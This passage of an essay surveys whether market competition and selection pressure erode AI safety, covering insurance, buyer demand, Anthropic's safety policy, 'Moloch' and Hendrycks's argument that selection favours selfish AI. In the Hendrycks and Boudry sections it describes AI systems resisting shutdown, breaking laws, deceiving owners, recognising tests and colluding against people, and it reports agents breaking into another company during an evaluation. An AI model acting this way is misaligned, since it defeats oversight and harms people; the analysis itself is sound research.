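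The new policies covered small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. Since buyers and sellers were finding each other, Trout saw little need for the government to step in, and was sceptical of proposals such as SB 813, a California bill on private bodies that would certify AI systems. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

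Catastrophes were a different matter. Existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limited what the insurer would pay for any one claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and gives several reasons why voluntary insurance won't change this:

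- A firm gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay anyway.
- The founders most likely to underestimate a risk are also the least likely to buy insurance against it.
- The largest companies can insure themselves through subsidiaries, which have no reason to challenge their parent company's judgement.
- Insurers don't want the business. From conversations with them, Trout expects that some would cover a few hundred million dollars at an annual price of 6% to 10% of that sum. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.5% or less. Much above $500 million, there would probably be no offers at all.

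Liability and voluntary insurance therefore work better against everyday harm, where developers already have commercial reasons to be careful, than against rare disasters that harm outsiders, where Trout thinks competition distorts safety decisions the most.

Trout proposes making insurance compulsory for the few companies at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or damage to infrastructure, and could not insure itself. The government would encourage the companies to form a mutual insurer and threaten that, if they didn't, it would make the insurance industry cover them at a higher price. A broad requirement with low coverage limits would achieve little, because insurers could spread small policies over many customers and wait to see what went wrong.

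The price of compulsory insurance alone probably wouldn't change what a racing developer does. Suppose the firm with $100 billion had to buy another $20 billion of cover, which would pay out only after the firm's own money had run out. (Weil prefers this order because it keeps all of the firm's own money at stake.) A fair premium would be $200 million without the extra month of testing and $100 million with it. Under strict liability, testing would then save the firm $600 million instead of $500 million, which is still less than the $800 million it would lose to its rival.

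The insurer's power to refuse cover could matter much more. If the law prohibited uninsured developers from operating, the insurer could make testing a condition of staying in business, and the firm's $800 million would no longer determine whether it tests. But an insurer with that power is hardly different from a licensing agency. It could stop only companies under its own country's jurisdiction, and a government that wanted those companies to win the race might not let it refuse them cover.

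## Whether buyers pay for safety

Customers can make an unsafe AI system less profitable by refusing to buy it or by paying more for a safer one. How much this helps depends on whom they want to protect. Buyers may want a system that won't fail them, and they may also want it not to harm anyone else. A developer can make a system more reliable for its buyers without reducing the risk to other people.

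Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to businesses and is considering two improvements. Each would cost $4 per customer and prevent $10 of expected harm.

| Improvement | Cost per customer | Harm prevented to the buyer | Harm prevented to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Less risk that the agent breaks into other companies' computers | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Buyers would pay up to 10 more for an agent that gives fewer wrong answers. Once one developer offers it, its rivals have to follow or lose customers, so competition spreads the improvement. But buyers would pay only 1 more to prevent break-ins, which might embarrass them or land them in court. Prevention costs the developer 4 per sale. If it raises its price by 4, it loses customers to a cheaper rival, and if it raises its price by only 1, it loses 3 on every sale. A monopolist would also lose 3 per sale, but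 it could cover the loss from its profits without worrying that a rival would undercut it. Buyers who cared about outsiders would cover the full cost only if they gave harm to others at least a third as much weight as harm to themselves.

Sometimes buyers pay for an AI system to do something that harms others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to create intimate images of others without their consent.

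Even when a disaster would kill the buyers too, none of them has a selfish reason to pay much for a safer product if one customer's choice barely changes the risk. Suppose a million customers use a system that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and each values their own life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 each. If the risk is proportional to the number of customers, one who leaves reduces it by only a millionth, which is worth one cent to that person. If they all left together, each would avoid the full $10,000 loss.

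When accidents do hurt the buyer, rivalry between buyers can make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Suppose two agencies sell similar trips, and safety training cuts one agency's costs by a quarter. With some plausible numbers in Tsoy's formula, that agency's profit rises by 63%, partly because it takes business from the other, whose profit falls by 21%. It would therefore be willing to pay more for the training than the training is worth to the two agencies together. Tsoy finds that competition between such businesses generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

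In Tsoy's model, the developer may still invest too little in safety. It pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, so it receives only part of the benefit. If it got half, it wouldn't spend 6 on training worth 10 to its customers, because it would get back only 5. A legal minimum would make it invest more, although a very strict one might drive it out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

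### When buyers can't tell which system is safe

Tsoy's travel agencies know how safe the chatbot is, but real buyers often don't. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen in such a market, using the example of second-hand cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. The owner of a good car wants to prove that it is good, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the buyer can't take the seller's word for it. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

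The same could happen with AI. Suppose a safe system is worth 27 to a buyer and costs 18 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 4.5. If 30% of systems are unsafe, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay up to 20.25, and safe developers can make a profit. If the share of unsafe systems rises to 60%, buyers will pay at most 13.5. Safe developers then lose money and leave the market, even though buyers would pay 18 for a system they knew to be safe.

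Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how 330 people choose in a market like this. Each participant was given 30 cases, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide each case themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%.

Participants with no information about the systems picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance, and they learned little over the 30 cases. Others saw an accuracy rating, which was high for all the good systems and for a third of the lemons. When three or six of the ten systems were lemons, these participants got about one more answer in ten right. With nine lemons, the rating brought no clear benefit. Only one in four highly rated systems was good in that market, compared with seven in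 eight when there were three lemons.

Full information didn't solve everything either. Participants who could identify a good system with certainty still used AI for only 58% of cases. (The experiment kept prices fixed, so it couldn't show whether good sellers would leave.)

Real AI systems are harder to rate. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compared models using ten safety evaluations each. The best and worst average scores were 34 points apart, but no model was statistically significantly better or worse than the others. A larger test might have shown significant differences, but many customers couldn't run one.

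Audits and certificates let buyers rely on a third party's word instead of the seller's. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominently displayed hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and drew customers to those with better grades. But published grades for health care also gave providers a reason to select their patients, and an AI company could similarly train a model to pass a particular test. Buyers also have to trust the certificate. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns automated investment services, reports that seals made shoppers trust online stores more, but that a 2024 study found no effect from AI certification labels.

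A company can publish the benchmarks on which it scores well and leave out the rest. This departs from the theory that sellers might disclose everything voluntarily. In that theory, the safest seller publishes its results, the next safest publishes too so as not to look worse, and eventually only unsafe sellers have a reason to stay silent.

Incident reports would help with failures that are too rare for any one customer to notice. If 10,000 customers each gave a system 1,000 tasks, they would see about ten cases of a one-in-a-million failure in total. They could learn from one another's cases if developers had to publish the reports.

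A contract can also make a seller's promise of safety credible. Suppose a failure costs the buyer 1,000, and the chance of one is 1% with a safe system and 5% with an unsafe one. Agreeing to pay for failures would cost the safe developer 10 on average and the unsafe developer 50. If the safe developer agrees to this and adds 20 to its price, the unsafe developer would lose 30 on average by matching the offer. But such agreements usually cover only the customer's losses.

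Better information about safety helps buyers protect themselves, but it protects outsiders only if buyers care about them or if a regulator, court or insurer uses it to set conditions.

### What buyers have paid for

Some of the most direct evidence on willingness to pay concerns people's own data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) let 610 participants choose whether to use an AI shopping assistant that needed their personal data. If the data leaked, a seller would charge them 30 coins (60 cents) more. Participants then bid real money for a label that would guarantee no leak in the next round. The label should have been worth at most 15 coins to anyone, but those who had used the assistant bid 17.7 on average, and the others 13.6.

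This is weaker evidence of a demand for privacy than it seems. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so people who chose a number near the middle would have bid about 15. A comparison group that faced a random surcharge instead of a leak bid about as much to avoid it. Participants who learned that their data had leaked then raised their bids by about three coins, but those who had to pay the surcharge did not. An actual incident may therefore increase demand for protection, at least among its victims.

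A survey reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict how much. If a reputation for safety works the same way, a developer that has one may gain customers without being able to charge each of them more.

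Businesses seem to care about security. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports for Fortune that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure. Many business customers also felt that Claude was harder to manipulate into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A company whose name is on the chatbot has its own reasons to want this kind of safety, which also protects outsiders.

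Claude was much more expensive than its rivals, and most businesses were willing to pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy. But it is hard to tell how much of the extra money was for safety. Figma chose Claude for its coding, Microsoft for its work with spreadsheets and presentations, and IBM partly for its handling of old programming languages. Anthropic's executives argue that reliability and safety are nearly inseparable. That is true of some safety work, such as training that improves instruction following, but not of testing for a disaster that no customer expects.

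Large buyers could demand more safety. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 88% of the market for business access to language models. With so few suppliers, a buyer that rejects one has few alternatives. But if a government required outside safety tests for a large contract, a supplier that refused would risk losing the contract to a competitor. Competition would then favour safety, if the government cared more about the tests than about getting the system quickly.

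There is little public evidence of customers paying to protect other people. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic reached the top of Apple's download charts after refusing Pentagon demands. Some people may have wanted to reward the company's stand, but publicity can also increase downloads, and downloading an app is not the same as paying for safety.

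The incidents of July to September 2026 could provide a better test. In July, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as METR reported in August. If OpenAI's customers cared enough about harm to others, some should have left or asked for new contract terms. There is still no good public evidence on whether they did. Total revenue would be a poor guide, because a fast-growing company can lose its most careful customers and still grow. Any customers who did leave might have been worried mainly about their own computers.

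### Anthropic's "race to the top"

A careful developer might also raise its rivals' standards. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and claims that "the market agrees". In such a race, one company shows that it can afford a precaution, and customers, employees and governments can then ask its rivals why they don't take it too.

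The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023 the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies.

Rivals followed Anthropic's safety policy to some extent. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies introduced similar filters to stop models from helping with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks, which also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivals may have improved in smaller ways too. *AISPA* (2026) found that the system prompts, or standing instructions,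 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their models gradually became more protective of users.

None of this shows that customers drove the change. The companies might have written similar policies anyway, because they faced many of the same risks and the same governments. Writing a framework is also easier than taking the precautions it may one day require. In the summer of 2025, nearly two years after its first policy, Anthropic got a D for existential safety planning in an index that Grey and Segerie reproduce, and no company scored higher.

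In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also stopped promising, on its own, to meet a security standard that would protect its models from theft by hostile states, and now only recommends this standard for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic feared falling behind less responsible developers. (The old policy already had an escape clause, at first only for extreme emergencies and later for cases where a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.)

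Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides rivalry. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, and governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any rival's more effective ones if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a race to the top, but worry that other companies will use the rest of the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. If rivals copy a leader, its example may lower standards as well as raise them.

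This record counts against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice about safety, at least for moderately expensive precautions. Anthropic introduced its current safeguards without waiting for an industry-wide rule, at what it calls reasonable cost. Its revenue was on course to grow about tenfold that year, so customers evidently didn't abandon it for being careful. But Anthropic says that the much stronger safeguards future models may need could be impossible without collective action.

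The pressure claim holds in a narrower form. Competition gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers can see and would suffer from themselves, but also to skimp on protection against rare disasters and harm to other people, because customers will pay little for that protection. Whether the fixed-structure claim is true depends less on customers than on whether governments will make developers disclose those dangers or pay for them.

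## Evolutionary selection and "Moloch"

A government that penalizes developers for dangerous systems also competes with governments that don't. Some writers conclude that no such rule can last, because those who hold back lose ground and are eventually replaced by those who don't. This is the best general argument for the fixed-structure claim.

Selection works differently from the race models, in which developers compare payoffs and choose. Even an owner who cares about people outside the firm needs money to stay in business. If careful firms keep closing or selling to careless ones, the industry becomes careless without anyone changing their mind.

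### The rats that gave up art

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for what is wrong with modern civilisation. Alexander uses it for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off. His examples range from arms races to cancer.

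In one of them, a few rats reach an island full of food. They eat well, make art in their spare time and breed until there are 10,000 of them, which is as many as the island can feed. One group then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. In each generation, slightly fewer of its members starve than in the other groups, and eventually no rat makes art. The island still feeds only 10,000 rats, so the survivors are no better off than their ancestors were when it first filled up.

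Suppose 1% of the rats start out as full-time foragers, and each leaves 10% more surviving young than an artist does. Foragers would make up half of the population after 48 generations and 99% after 96. If they left twice as many surviving young as the artists, they would reach half in seven generations.

Alexander thinks the same thing happens whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up do well, and the others have to follow or disappear. Once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead any more, but the thing they valued is gone. He sees four reasons why this hasn't already happened to everything people care about:

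- Resources are sometimes plentiful. The rats could afford art while the island was filling up, and Alexander thinks humanity is now in a similar period.
- Cruelty has physical limits. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.
- Competitors often have to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to sell coffee that Americans like and hire workers who could go elsewhere.
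- People coordinate, through laws, customs and agreements that somebody enforces.

He expects technology to weaken the first three. Agents that can copy themselves quickly would use up any spare resources, and a plantation with coffee-picking robots doesn't need to please workers. That leaves coordination, which has to include everyone. A country that restrains itself still has to compete with foreign armies and foreign companies, so it can join the race, lose, or spend more and more on defense.

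This is close to the fixed-structure claim, but Alexander sees a way out. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition permanently. But this hope could make an AI race worse. If the first superintelligence will rule forever, each developer has a very strong reason to make sure it is theirs. In the 2013 race model, that would mean high enmity and less safety.

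According to Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That little unselfishness may be enough when people are choosing whether to cooperate and the temptation to cheat is small. It doesn't help the artists on the island, who die out however nice they are, unless they use their niceness to organise against the foragers.

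### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He directs the Center for AI Safety, and he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His argument has five premises:

1. AI systems vary. Hendrycks expects many systems instead of one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Some users will tell their systems never to break the law, and others will tell them only not to get caught.
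2. Each generation resembles the last. Developers adapt existing models and imitate their rivals' models. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data.
3. Some kinds of system spread more than others, because more people buy them or copy them.
4. Companies and armed forces do much of the selecting, and competition pushes them to give up control. A company might check its AI's advertisements carefully at first and stop after a year without mistakes. Later it might let the system plan whole campaigns, with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
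5. Selfish traits help a system spread. If one system is easy to switch off and another has made itself indispensable, the second is more likely to survive. A system that is willing to break the law also has more options than one that isn't.

The first three are the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. They don't require genes, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers and ideologies too.

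By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly in this sense. The definition is so broad that a translation program that puts translators out of work could count as selfish, even though it deceives nobody and would let anyone switch it off. Evidence that AI will be selfish in this sense is therefore not evidence that it will seize power.

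Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for it would protect people from advanced AI. Animals help those who can return the favour, and people would soon have little to offer AIs. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but a group made up only of AIs might beat one that includes people. An intelligent system might discover that harming people is wrong, but this would protect us only if the system cared about avoiding wrong.

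### Escaping selection

Hendrycks nevertheless writes that it is possible to "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", and he devotes more than a quarter of his paper to ways of doing so. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral views instead of maximising one. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and use other AI systems to inspect a model's inner workings for deception. He expects AI systems to evolve ways around each of these safeguards, so he wants to combine them.

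He also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI systems and people that would band together against any system that tried to take over. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI systems in the group colluded against people. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". Finally, he advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive.

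Hendrycks thinks the outcome is likely by default, but he says that enough coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on, so he doesn't hold the fixed-structure claim.

### Selection needs a direction

Hendrycks argues that since natural selection is certain under Lewontin's conditions, the only open question is how intense it will be. But its direction is open too. He refers to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is usually written as:

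Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes to the trait during copying.

Suppose 20 out of 100 AI systems deceive their owners. Each honest system leaves one copy, and each deceptive system leaves 1.2 on average because it makes itself look more useful than it is. The next generation has 24 deceptive systems out of 104, so their share rises to 23%. If developers retrain half of the deceptive copies to be honest, the share falls to 12%. If owners delete a third of the deceptive systems before anyone copies them, the share falls to 17%. In all three cases, AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, but deception becomes more common only in the first.

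The argument therefore depends on what companies and armed forces select for. Hendrycks's evidence that they select against safety is mainly historical. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned on their own and were much harder to understand. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

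Hendrycks blames competition for this loss of control. But self-taught systems were far more capable and versatile, so a developer with no rivals would have wanted them too. The history shows that people gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that competition made them do so.

### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Dogs are mostly friendly to people because breeders chose friendly ones.

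Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, variation is random, changes are small, and organisms inherit their traits from a few parents. AI engineers have some idea of what a change will do, sometimes redesign a whole system at once, and borrow ideas from competitors. Most importantly, they select with a purpose. Boudry and Friederich argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, so it isn't clear that selection by engineers would produce it, even in a ruthless market.

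Boudry (2025), in a post also called *The Selfish Machine*, uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. People decide which dogs breed, but most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. By this test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. For example, developers hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages someone to commit suicide. This argument dates from February 2025, and it gets weaker as companies let AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors.

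One problem with the comparison, even while people stay in control, is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters". Deleting every system that fails a test can therefore favour systems that recognise the test, as happened with Charles Ofria's simulated organisms. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people often behave well when they might get caught.

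The other problem is that breeders, like the buyers of AI systems, choose for their own benefit. As Boudry acknowledges, people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners. He is probably right that even hostile states wouldn't want an AI that turned on its makers, but they might want one that could deceive and overpower everyone else. Such an AI could use the same skills against them if their control failed.

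Boudry and Hendrycks both use aviation as an example of how a competitive industry can become safe. Boudry credits passengers, who avoid airlines that seem dangerous. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks credits the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. Both explanations are plausible, and both depend on someone noticing danger and penalizing the airline for it.

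Boudry's other example is nuclear power. People once worried that competition between operators would erode safety standards. Instead, public fear of radiation led to rules so strict that, in Boudry's view, nuclear power is now excessively safe and reactors are too slow and expensive to build. This example challenges the fixed-structure claim because political pressure changed what operators could profitably do, but it doesn't show that competition made reactors safe.

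Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Selection could also be much faster in that case. A trait that gives AI systems the same 10% advantage the foraging rats had would need 48 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half. If developers released a new generation every six months, that would take 24 years, and they could intervene at any point. If the systems copied themselves every minute, it would take 48 minutes.

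### When the breeders are under pressure

Domestication protects people only if the breeders are free to choose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four colleagues, questions whether they are. It argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need disappears. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

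These changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or disobeying an order. A perfectly obedient system may do little to protect people if the company or government that controls it no longer needs them. Alexander's coffee plantation likewise stops needing its workers once it can buy robots.

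This is a good reply to Boudry and Friederich, but it shows only that the people and institutions doing the choosing are under pressure. Selection works best in a large population with high turnover, like the rats on the island. There are only about 200 countries, which seldom disappear, and few companies at the frontier of AI. In such small groups, a few people's decisions can matter more than selection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose ways to measure and limit the influence of AI, which would be easier to introduce while governments still depend on their citizens. On this view, the structure can still be changed but could become fixed.

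War is the hardest case. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who would run a 10% risk of losing control of their AI systems by giving them more autonomy, but would certainly lose the war if they refused and the enemy went ahead. If autonomy would otherwise guarantee victory, they should accept it unless losing control is at least ten times as bad as losing the war. If autonomy on both sides would otherwise give each an even chance of winning, the threshold drops to 5.5 times.

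So something like the no-choice claim does hold for countries at war, if defeat is bad enough. But the calculation, like Tan's, treats the enemy's decision as fixed. Hendrycks cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that hostile countries can agree to limit dangerous technologies, though he adds that the dangers remain.

### Fishers who didn't empty the sea

Hendrycks uses overfishing to explain how people can cause a disaster that none of them wants. Each fisher does best by catching as much as possible, but together they destroy the fish population. This is the "tragedy of the commons", which many people once thought only private ownership or government control could prevent.

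The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied real shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. One of the cases in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers used to fight over the best places. In the 1970s they began experimenting with a system in which they listed the fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day, each boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The rule needed little other policing, because the fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would find anyone who had taken it out of turn.

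In Alexander's terms, the fishers had arranged things so that restraint didn't put anyone at a disadvantage. Ostrom objected to how people used the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma in politics. She argued that theorists hold the rules of a game fixed to make it easier to analyse, and readers then assume that real people can't change them. Her argument is a direct challenge to the fixed-structure claim, and it is older than any of the AI race models.

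Ostrom also described communities that failed. The successful ones tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could change themselves, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. AI developers have some of these advantages, since few are at the frontier and they watch one another closely. But they can't keep foreign companies out of the industry as fishers can keep strangers out of a bay. Starting with small penalties also makes sense only if everyone survives the first offence. Ostrom's cases refute the claim that those who restrain themselves always lose, but they don't show that AI developers could do what the fishers of Alanya did.

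### SAFE and UNSAFE

An evolutionary game shows how the direction of selection depends on payoffs. In *To regulate or not*, which came out in 2019 and appeared in a journal in revised form in 2020, The Anh Han and three colleagues describe a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. (The game later became the basis of an experiment with human players.)

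The race takes W rounds of work. Each round brings a benefit b, and the first to finish also wins a much larger prize B. Players who are level share these. In each round, a player chooses one of two actions:

- SAFE costs c and moves at a speed of 1.
- UNSAFE costs nothing and moves at a speed of s, which is greater than 1. A player who is always UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round there is also some chance that someone discovers the UNSAFE behaviour, and the player then earns nothing for that round.

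In a short race, the prize matters so much that we can ignore b and c. We can then work out which action is better for the players and which one spreads:

1. If both players are SAFE, each expects half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round.
2. If both are UNSAFE, they finish s times sooner but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. Each expects s(1 − p)B/(2W) per round.
3. Both are therefore better off being SAFE if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.
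4. Now suppose a player is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. A SAFE player gets half the prize against a SAFE rival and almost nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player gets the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one. That is three times as much, multiplied by s(1 − p) for speed and risk.
5. SAFE therefore earns more, and tends to spread, only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

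When UNSAFE players are 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

| Probability of disaster (p) | Which action spreads | Which is better for the players | Effect of enforcing SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | UNSAFE | SAFE | Helpful |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Little or none |

The middle row is the only one where selection leads the players to an outcome they would rather avoid. The range in that row widens to about 0% to 67% when UNSAFE players are only slightly faster, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

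The upper limit rises with more teams. If we extend the calculation to five teams and treat every possible number of UNSAFE rivals as equally likely, SAFE spreads only when p is above about 94%. The lower limit stays at 33%, so adding competitors widens the range in which regulation helps.

At p = 60%, UNSAFE takes over in a short race, while SAFE strategies take over in a long one with the same speeds and risks. In the long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize for finishing first, and players have time to respond to each other. One strategy starts out SAFE and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. When outsiders seldom discover UNSAFE behaviour, this strategy does better against UNSAFE players than unconditional safety does, but it does worse when they often discover it.

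Regulation can also do harm in a long race. With the values Han and colleagues use, b = 4 and c = 1, two SAFE players earn 1 each per round. If nobody catches them, two UNSAFE players each earn 2 times the probability of avoiding disaster. When disaster is less than 50% likely, both players are better off being UNSAFE, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

A regulator can reverse the direction of selection by changing the payoffs, as liability does. In a short two-player race where UNSAFE players are 1.5 times as fast and p is 60%, UNSAFE spreads. But if a regulator confiscates the winnings of more than about 44% of the UNSAFE players who avoid disaster, SAFE spreads instead.

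In a 2020 follow-up, Han and others let developers copy only those they were connected to. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, the behavior that spread conflicted less with what was good for the group. The results also suggested that regulators could influence the whole population by focusing on those few developers.

Han and colleagues report that their main results hold when the players in a race share the damage from a disaster. But comparing the players' payoffs still leaves out everyone else. Suppose each disaster also causes outsiders four times the loss it causes the UNSAFE player. In the short race, UNSAFE is then better overall only if p is below about 7%, instead of 33%. It still spreads at any risk up to 78%, because the harm to outsiders is an externality.

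## What people and companies do under competition

The Anh Han, who helped devise the evolutionary race game with SAFE and UNSAFE players, has since run a version of it with people. He and Elias Fernández Domingos reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against another.

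### People in a race

The rules were:

- In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moves them one and a half.
- Two Safe players earn 1 point each for the round and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance after each round that it ends.
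- Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they share the prize.
- A winner may then have a setback and lose everything it earned in the game. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser runs no risk.

The table shows the expected payoffs for a nine-round game, which is the average length, and what participants did from the second round on.

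| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against an always Unsafe rival | How often participants chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They weren't. At 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. People's general attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice between six gambles, didn't predict how they played either. (Participants did choose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, a level that the experimenters added later.)

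The rules partly explain why Unsafe was so popular. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and both players always choose Safe, except that one chooses Unsafe once. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback, so its expected payoff rises from 59 to 99. Such a small lead is worth that much only if the winner takes everything, and Arbel and Tokson deny that this is true of AI.

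### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a participant who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time would then choose it 61% of the time.

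That figure is probably too high. The analysis the experimenters had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, and it gives about 1.3 instead of 1.9. In the example, that is a rise from 45% to 52%. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. So some of what looks like copying may come from differences between pairs.

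The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

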